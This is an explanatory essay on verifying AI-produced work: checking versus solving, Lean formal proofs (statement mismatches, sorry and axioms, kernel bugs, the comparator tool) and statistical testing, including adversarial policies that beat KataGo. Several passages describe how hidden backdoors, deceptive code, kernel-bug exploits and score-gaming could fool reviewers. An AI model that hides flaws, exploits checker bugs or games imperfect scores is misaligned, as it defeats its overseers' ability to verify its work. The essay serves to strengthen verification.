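AI safety researcher John Wentworth has a counterexample to the claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Writing a computer program that eventually halts is trivial, but no method can decide for every program whether it will halt. Wentworth thinks people get their intuition from NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Saying that checking is easier than finding within NP therefore covers only problems that are easy to check.

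Christiano replied that a customer doesn't have to judge every possible program, but can ask for one that obviously halts and send back anything unclear. Wentworth objected that a dishonest supplier would look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't. Christiano answered that somebody else could then point out the trick, and that confirming a specific accusation is much easier than finding the fault unaided. He had looked at some entries in a contest for deceptive code, and thought that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone had pointed them out. Wentworth was not reassured, because Christiano's examples could not include a trick too subtle for anyone to confirm.

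Christiano's policy of sending back unclear work is a good one when plenty of clear work is available, as with programs that halt. With superhuman strategies, the policy can mean giving up a great deal, because the best ones may be impossible to check. A Go player who demanded a complete check of each move would have had to reject nearly every opening move AlphaGo suggested.

Wentworth's other argument, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), compares work done by AI to consumer products. He believes that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find a fault that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers can't see, and he expects AI work to go wrong in the same way. One reader replied that when they look into popular products, they mostly discover clever features they had missed,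 and that a purchase can be worthwhile even if a much longer investigation would have found something better.

Wentworth also says he could not write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him. Another reader pointed out that this difficulty differs from the one in complexity theory, where some mathematical questions are hard to check because the only known method is very slow. Nobody can describe even a slow method for identifying the best refrigerator, because the buyer hasn't settled what "best" means. A narrower claim, such as that the refrigerator stays below 5°C in a hot kitchen, is easy to check, but a refrigerator with an annoying hum could still pass.

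Leike himself accepts several exceptions. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but without the key it is very hard to tell that the result is a picture of a dog. Someone who controls the random numbers used to train an AI system can plant a hidden weakness in it, which a reviewer unaware of this trick would miss. And if code is too dangerous to run before a review, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Leike and Wentworth agree that some work is hard to check, but disagree about how much of the important work is. Someone judging one strategy can leave that question open and ask whether the strategy comes with a certificate.

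In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with doing them. A Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. A diet is easy to propose ("Eat only bison and broccoli") but would take years to test. Wei notes that preparation can move a task from one group to another. An answer key makes a maths problem easy to mark, and good tests make a program easier to check.

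According to Wei, AI learns a task most easily when people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

None of Wei's five conditions requires a complete check. He says, for example, that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can confirm that photos load, but can't confirm that private messages are hidden from strangers. AI may therefore improve fastest at tasks that people can score quickly, including those where the score misses something important.

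The effort of checking also depends on how much there is to check. Leike's comparison of 1,000 hours of writing with 12 hours of reviewing assumed human authors. Martin Monperrus observes that AI can now produce a paper in minutes, while each one still takes a reviewer hours. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he concludes that automated papers need automated verification.

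## Accepting a proof that a computer has checked

Proof assistants already give mathematicians the automated verification that Monperrus calls for. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. When Lean accepts a proof, people can rely on the theorem even if an AI wrote the proof and nobody has read it. But people also say "checked in Lean" about files that prove something different from the result in the headline, so readers need to find out which statement Lean checked.

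### Why nobody has to read the proof

In an ordinary paper, mathematicians skip many small steps, assuming readers can fill them in. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step is checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that checking them usually requires a computer.

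Even 2 + 2 = 4 has a formal proof. Lean builds the natural numbers by starting from 0 and repeatedly taking the next number. It defines addition by two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + next(b) = next(a + b). Since 2 is next(1) and 1 is next(0), the rules give

2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4.

Each step of the proof applies a rule or a definition, and a program can confirm it by comparing symbols. In Lean, this program is the kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as a small trusted component that has to check every proof. The rest of Lean, including the tools that look for proofs and fill in missing steps, can be full of mistakes without letting a bad proof through, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. If an AI finds a proof by guessing wildly and the kernel accepts it, the theorem is as well established as if a careful professor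 had written the proof.

A formal proof is a certificate, like the two primes that confirm a factorisation, though it is usually much longer. Checking it is enough to establish every case of the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is about infinitely many equations, which no computer could try one by one, but its proof is finite and covers them all.

Writing such proofs used to be slow. Formalising Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI systems now do this work much faster. They can also use the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, a shared library, without proving them again.

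On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with new mathematical results. Its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), and the papers name only "OpenAI" as their author. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses them in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. The post says that around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which would be about 325, but it also gives a figure of 290 theorems with Lean code. The figures probably differ because one theorem can take up more than one paper.

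OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. A kernel is good at catching this kind of mistake because no rule allows a minus to turn into a plus. Still, the withdrawals are only weak evidence that the code made a difference. If 55% of the papers had no code, three papers picked at random would all lack it about 17% of the time.

Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the Proofs and Prompts article, believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them himself. That is fair, but most of mathematics relies on authority in the same way. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* points out that no researcher can personally verify every result they build on, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they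 trust. Anyone who doubts a result verified in Lean can at least run the check again, which nobody can do with a referee's opinion.

Buzzard gives four questions to ask before believing that a result is correct because Lean checked it, especially if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
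4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

He adds that for many of the OpenAI papers, nobody has yet answered all four questions, although he has no reason to expect bad answers.

### Does the code state the right theorem?

Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. Buzzard's example is a two-line definition called "FermatsLastTheorem". In ordinary notation, it is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles, because Lean allows false statements to be defined. A correct version, quoted in Asher's *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026), requires a, b and c to be greater than 0.

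Buzzard's faulty version is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof and people would notice the mistake as soon as they tried to write one. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more worrying. Karazoupis (2026) made one on purpose in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a subtraction. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is 0, so a condition like "p + q − n = 0" holds whenever p + q is at most n. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the condition for 20, because 6 − 20 = 0, and for every other even number from 6 upwards.

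All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the statement he submitted is true. But that statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture, and running more checkers would not have revealed the difference. In a test of 999,998 even numbers, the pair 3 and 3 gave the correct sum for only one.

A Lean expert can usually judge a short statement at a glance, but a statement in advanced mathematics may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The file with the statement relies on more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked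 these definitions carefully.

He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, because some mistakes in the statement would have made a proof impossible. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and no proof of it could pass the check. However, a proof would not reveal a definition so broad that it put too many groups on the list, because that would only make the theorem easier to prove, as with the altered Goldbach conjecture. Somebody therefore still has to read the 5,600 lines. That is a lot of work, but those lines are about 2% of the code behind the statement and include none of the proof.

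The mismatch is much easier to see in some of OpenAI's papers. For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard thinks the corollary is already an impressive achievement, and he suspects OpenAI published while some of the formal proofs were unfinished. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

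The same thing happens on a small scale. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, from an AI-written website, describes applying Buzzard's questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files prove.

### Does the code compile?

To compile a Lean project, a computer reads the files, expands them into full formal proofs and passes those to the kernel for checking. Until the project has compiled, the code is only a proposed proof.

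Fermat's Last Theorem is the largest case so far to receive a careful outside test. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days, working largely on its own and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The code has more than 13.4 million lines, which would take a person 465 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

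Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it could not delete his files, and started to compile it. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the code then compiled successfully, though it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling all of Mathlib.

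A completed check is especially useful when a proof comes in separate pieces. The main argument in Anthropic's code works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards. An earlier Lean proof by other mathematicians covers the odd primes called "regular", which include every odd prime below 37, so the two proofs together cover every odd prime. A human reader might overlook a gap at exponent 13, but the kernel would not accept a theorem about every exponent from 3 up if one were missing.

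The result changed hardly anyone's opinion of the theorem. Buzzard had been 99.9% sure that the existing proof was right, and most number theorists were even surer. He finds the work exciting because it shows that an AI can translate thousands of pages of difficult mathematics into a form a computer can check.

Some projects are already bigger. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, mentions one with more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion. The present way of running outside checkers doesn't work at that size. Only the company that wrote such a proof may have a computer able to compile it, and other people would then have to take the company's word for it.

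Waiting for the check to finish is sensible. In September 2026 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster made public three results with Lean proofs but held back a fourth because its verification had not finished, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). But a proof can fail to compile even when the mathematics is right. Two of Artificial Wasteland's files stopped compiling because of changes in newer releases of Lean, and the site repaired both without altering any theorem. Authors can avoid this confusion by saying which release they used.

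### Does it prove what it states?

A Lean file can compile even when a proof is missing. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a proof so that they can work on other parts first, and it gives a warning where the word appears. But if the main theorem relies on an earlier result whose proof is missing, the editor still shows the usual tick marks beside the main theorem, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains.

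Authors can also add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard and harmless. Someone who added the Goldbach conjecture as a fourth could "prove" it in one line by citing the axiom. A single command exposes both problems by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including any "sorry", which Lean records as an axiom.

This is enough protection against an honest author's mistakes. A dishonest author may be able to get around it, because Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean builds the proof. Such a program might add a theorem that the kernel never checked, or change the notation so that a familiar-looking statement means something else. The Lean manual recommends treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as if they came from a dishonest author. The reason for this caution is the lack of review, not suspicion of any particular AI.

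For these cases the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file, and the other side supplies the proof. Comparator builds the proof inside a sandbox and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, where the supplied code cannot interfere, it confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file and then runs the kernel on the exported proof. The user also lists the permitted axioms, according to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Comparator can also run a second, independently written checker.

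This arrangement stops the person who wrote the proof from choosing the statement it is checked against. Buzzard ran comparator on the Fermat code, and the code passed. Asher also reports that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the theorem and uses only the standard axioms.

Comparator would not have helped with the altered Goldbach conjecture, because the person asking the question had misstated it. The manual mentions this limit and lists other things users still have to trust. For instance, the sandbox must be secure, and the checkers must not all have bugs that let the same false proof through.

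### Could the kernel be wrong?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry" and passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main outside checker.

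Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, which showed that the fault had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture. A person can prove anything from a contradiction. If 0 = 1 were a theorem, for example, multiplying both sides by 5 and adding 7 would show that 7 = 12.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two checkers had unrelated bugs. When processing certain complicated definitions, Lean's kernel failed to check a component that did not appear in the final result. Nanoda checked that component but failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof contained an expression that passed both checkers. Nanoda's developer had fixed his bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so Kumar's proof passed only the older version of Nanoda. De Moura's team produced a fix for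 Lean's kernel within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

Oddly, one proof hit two separate bugs at the same time. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026) took the episode as an argument against relying on second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and a second checker had now accepted the faulty Collatz disproof too. Second checkers need a stored copy of the full proof, which takes up a lot of memory, and he compared this to towing a spare car that doesn't start when the first one breaks down. Paulson prefers a design in which the programming language stops any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so the proof doesn't need to be stored.

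De Moura reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that an attacker could tamper with the computer's memory or write proof files directly, so the kernel has to check a finished proof in a separate process. He also has newer evidence that a second checker can catch mistakes in the kernel. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. He found several, and the second checker Nanoda caught them all. Selsam was deliberately looking for these bugs, and nobody had published a false theorem based on them, so Paulson's observation about real cases may still be true.

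Two checkers help most when different people write them in different ways, as with chess tablebases. A third Lean checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author copied that part of the design.

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, and a proof that it is correct, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a computer scientist who works on Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts also holds in a version of set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless that set theory contains one. This assurance is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A bug in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could also make it go wrong. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming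 language, with a proof that the translation follows the same method.

When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it. Breitner counts 36 checkers now available. He also says he has not yet seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. That is one person's experience, but he follows these bugs more closely than almost anyone.

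Even a perfect kernel would be useless if the logic it implements contained a contradiction. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Lean uses type theory, while most mathematicians learn set theory as the foundation of their subject. Werner showed that set theory can be translated into a type theory of the kind Lean uses. He also translated one version of that type theory back into set theory, extended with assumptions that certain very large infinite sets exist. A contradiction in that version would therefore mean a contradiction in the extended set theory, and few mathematicians expect one there.

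The evidence suggests that someone deciding whether to accept a theorem should spend most of their time on the first question. The Collatz disproof depended on two bugs, which programmers have fixed. One release contained 38 cases in which the code failed to state a paper's main theorem, and none of them required a bug.

### The written argument can still be wrong

An AI's result often comes as a readable paper with Lean code beside it. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the code may confirm only the theorem, without confirming the paper line by line.

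Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a short proof with a deliberate mistake in it, which factorised the expression as

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

and said that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, as setting x = 0 shows: the original expression gives 1 and the factorised one gives −1. Besides, x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean. It returned code that compiled, because it had found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and used that instead. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

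They then looked at a famous result. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down after a finite time when an external force acts on it. The company published a paper and a Lean proof. One step in the paper solves a simpler equation for a given function F and needs to show that the solution, written N⁻¹F, doesn't vary too wildly. Let ‖G‖ᵣ stand for the largest value, ignoring signs, that G or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. The paper and the corresponding Lean code then give different bounds:

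- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here C and K are numbers that don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over five extra derivatives of F instead of four.

The difference comes from the two proofs, which both split F into waves of different frequencies and add up each wave's contribution to the solution. In the paper, a wave's contribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/r³, where r is its frequency. In two dimensions the number of waves near frequency r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. In the Lean proof, the contributions shrink like 1/r⁴, which makes the sum easier to control but requires one more derivative.

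The functions in the first example are smooth, so they have derivatives of every order, including a fifth. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in a bound on the fluid's pressure, where the Lean version includes an extra quantity and reaches its result by a substantially different argument. They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error, and they say the Lean code shows that the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct.

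They also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text into Lean faithfully, and that this problem is even harder than deciding whether a program will halt. This result has little bearing on any single paper. When they asked ChatGPT to compare the lemma in the paper with its Lean version, it found the extra derivative in under three and a half minutes.

Asher found similar differences in the Fermat proof by having one AI agent compare parts of the code with the published papers and a second agent check the first agent's reports. Some intermediate results in the code cover only the special case that the proof needs, and others use different definitions. None of the differences he investigated was an error in the papers or the code.

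Whether the differences between the paper and the Lean code matter depends on which result the reader wants to use. A physicist who needs to know only that such a flow can break down can rely on the Lean theorem and ignore the paper. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in another proof has to check the paper's argument for it, because the Lean code proves only the five-derivative version.

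## How many good results are enough when only a sample can be checked

A formal proof covers every case of a theorem, but most strategies come with nothing like it. A hospital can't try a diagnostic program on every future patient, and a delivery company can't run a new routing plan through every possible day of traffic. They can only test a sample. A sample can still justify using a strategy that nobody understands, provided the testers follow a few steps:

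1. Decide how often the strategy may fail, and in what conditions people will use it.
2. Choose the strategy before the test begins.
3. Try it on fresh cases drawn from those conditions, and count every failure.
4. Have somebody look for the failures that a random sample would miss.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a strategy passes n independent trials in a row. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

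p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a strategy goes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and 30,000 support one below 0.01%. The 95% means that a strategy with a failure rate above the limit would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the rate is 95% likely to be below the limit, which also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

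With very few trials, the exact formula is better than the shortcut. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses it to put an upper limit on how often someone could pass an exam question just by pasting it into an AI, and the same arithmetic applies to failures. If an AI succeeds in all five trials, that shows only that its failure rate is below 45%. Ten successes without a failure show that the rate is below 26%, and it takes 29 to show that it is below 10%. AlphaZero's 100 games without a loss put its chance of losing to that version of Stockfish below about 3%.

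A single failure raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7, so supporting a failure rate below 1% would take about 470 trials. If somebody repairs the strategy after a failure, the count should normally start again from zero, because the repaired strategy has no record yet. Restarting the count without changing the strategy is cheating, because a tester who keeps restarting will eventually get a clean record. A strategy that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through any given 300 trials without a failure.

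The acceptable failure rate depends on how often people will use the strategy and how much harm a failure would do. A strategy with 300 clean trials could fail ten times in its next thousand uses without contradicting its record. That may be fine for sorting holiday photos, but not for setting drug doses. If even one failure would be a disaster, the required number of trials soon becomes impractical. Showing that the expected number of failures in a thousand uses is below 0.01 would take 300,000 clean trials.

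### Repeating a question is not a new trial

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, and AI systems often break this assumption. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. From these tries, the researchers calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 right answers out of 16.

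GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, but got all 16 right for only 92.4% of the groups. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%. The researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. They do show that a model with a high single-try score can be much less likely to get everything right, which matters to a company that needs every step of a long automated job to succeed.

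The drop would have been much bigger if the errors had been independent. A model that is right 97.8% of the time would then answer 16 questions in a row correctly about 70% of the time, and one that is right 91.2% of the time would do so only about 23% of the time. The real figures are higher because the errors are concentrated on the same questions. Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

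When errors cluster on particular questions, users who can find out which ones can avoid them. But clustering also means that 300 right answers to the same question are evidence only about that question. To support a claim about a whole range of cases, testers have to draw new cases from that range.

### Choosing the best of many

A worthless strategy for predicting coin flips has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten out of ten right. If 1,000 such strategies are tested on ten flips each, on average about one will have a perfect record. Seen alone, that record would look like strong evidence of skill.

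The remedy is to choose a strategy first and then test it on fresh trials. Suppose one strategy that works is hidden among the 1,000 worthless ones. After the first ten flips, about two strategies will have perfect records, the one that works and a lucky one, so a strategy with a perfect record has only about an even chance of working. If it then gets ten more flips right, the odds that it works rise to about 1,000 to 1.

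Testers can also require more trials of every candidate strategy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* divides the permitted 5% error by the number of strategies tested. With 1,000 strategies, this raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 9.9, so each strategy would need roughly 990 clean trials to support a failure rate below 1%. Testing them all would take nearly a million trials, while 300 fresh trials are enough for a single strategy chosen beforehand.

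Selection matters here because AI systems often find strategies by trying many and keeping the ones that score best. AlphaEvolve works this way, but selection did no harm in its matrix problem because anyone can check the winning scheme completely. A share-trading rule picked because it would have made money on past prices can't be checked completely, so a buyer should ask how many rules the seller tried and how the chosen one did on prices that played no part in the choice. If the seller adjusts the rule after a bad result and tries it on those prices again, the prices become part of the selection and no longer provide an independent test.

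### A poker match and a cancer trial

Luck can hide a large difference in skill at poker. Carnegie Mellon University's poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against professionals in 2015 and finished behind three of them, but its makers decided that this was too few hands, according to Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon AI Ups the Ante in 20-Day Poker Fest* (2017). They increased the number for the next match, in January 2017, and Brown and Sandholm (2017) report that their new program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four top professionals over 20 days.

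The organisers also removed much of the luck of the deal. Carnegie Mellon University explains that they paired the professionals and gave one member of each pair the same cards that the computer held against the other. Good cards therefore helped both sides. The partners sat in separate rooms so that neither could learn the other's cards.

Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). If the hands are independent, luck alone had only a 0.02% chance of producing a margin this large. That implies a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of about 0.04 big blinds. After the first 10,000 hands, the standard error would have been about 0.14, almost as large as the lead, so a two-day match of that length would have given little evidence that Libratus was the better player.

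The hands were not strictly independent, because both sides adapted. Each night Libratus worked out better replies to a few of the bet sizes its opponents had used most. We therefore can't tell from the match how the first morning's version would have done without these updates. Brown and Sandholm still consider the margin unambiguous, which seems right for a lead of that size over so many hands.

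A Swedish trial applied the same approach to breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it, and helped them spot suspicious areas. Random assignment evens out other differences between the groups.

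The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and usually before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Before the trial, the researchers required that AI screening not lead to 20% more of these cancers. The data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI screening narrowly met that condition, but the trial does not show that it reduces interval cancers.

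Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and in both groups 98.5% of the women without cancer correctly got a clear result. Interval cancers are rare, so even a trial this large left a lot of uncertainty about them. Applying the interval cancer rates to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 82 cases with AI and 93 without.

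The trial did not require anyone to know how the AI recognises a tumour. It also tested radiologists and AI working together, which is how hospitals would use the system. Testing them together matters because doctors may ignore good advice or trust bad advice, which a test of the AI alone would not show.

### Medicine already accepts treatments this way

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long relied on a treatment's results when they cannot explain how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

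London also points out that treatments with convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, and more of them got cancer and died than in the comparison group. London concludes that rejecting a more accurate program because nobody can explain it may lead to more deaths, but he would limit each program to the exact task on which tests have shown that it works.

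One of his examples shows why the exact task matters. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as low risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they died less often. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would take away the care that made it accurate. Nobody could have foreseen this failure from the network's excellent record on past patients alone, but a doctor who knew why asthma patients survived could have predicted it.

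London's argument is therefore strongest for treatments and programs tested in a randomised trial that matches how people will use them. It gives much less support to a program that has only scored well on old records.

### Opponents who look for the weakness

A random sample shows how often failures turn up by chance, but an opponent can search for them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies.

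The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. It wins by luring KataGo into a position where a large ring of KataGo's stones is about to be captured, a danger KataGo does not detect. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

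KataGo's results against strong players didn't reveal this, because strong players don't normally play that way. Even 30,000 games against them without a failure would be evidence of a low failure rate only against opponents who choose moves the same way. An opponent who knows how to cause a mistake can make it happen in nearly every game, even if it would come up by chance in only one game in a million.

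Developers then tried to fix the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the defended programs against newly trained adversaries:

| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-made ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
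| More practice, including positions from both new attacks, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The researchers also built a strong Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness, but ring attacks beat that program too.

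The defences worked against the attacks they were built for. Practice on ring positions, for example, stopped KataGo from ever losing to the original adversary. A developer who tested only against known attacks would have seen a perfect record and concluded that the problem was solved.

If somebody has a reason to make a strategy fail, it is more useful to ask how much effort it takes to find a new way to beat it. Tseng and colleagues measure this by comparing the computing power used to train the attacker and the defender. After nine rounds of attack and defence, the separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Because an attack takes so little, a sponsor of a high-stakes contest should not rely on such a program, however many games it has won.

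### When the conditions change

Strategies can also fail without an opponent when people use them somewhere different from where they tested them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They measured success by the chance that a network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect network would get 1.

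One network, trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), scored 0.931 on new patients from those two places but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Mixing patients from the two hospitals had inflated the network's high score. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so ranking patients only by hospital would have scored 0.861. Other networks identified the hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, so the pneumonia network could have used this shortcut. It scored 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals where it had trained.

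Networks trained at a single site did perform worse at some others. The network trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on NIH patients, and the one trained at the NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, so a good result at one new hospital doesn't guarantee a good result at the next.

For a claim about new hospitals, the number to use in the rule of three is the number of hospitals, not the number of X-rays, because each hospital is one trial however many patients it has. Five hospitals without a failure would show only that the network fails at fewer than 45% of hospitals.

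Hardware can cause the same problem. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used simulated evolution to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. He tested every candidate on a real chip and kept the best ones as parents for the next generation. The final circuit worked very well, but it relied on physical quirks of that chip. Some of its parts had no wired connection to the rest, yet the circuit did worse when he disabled them. It also did worse when he moved it to another area of the same chip. Thousands of successful trials had not revealed this because they had all used the same small area.

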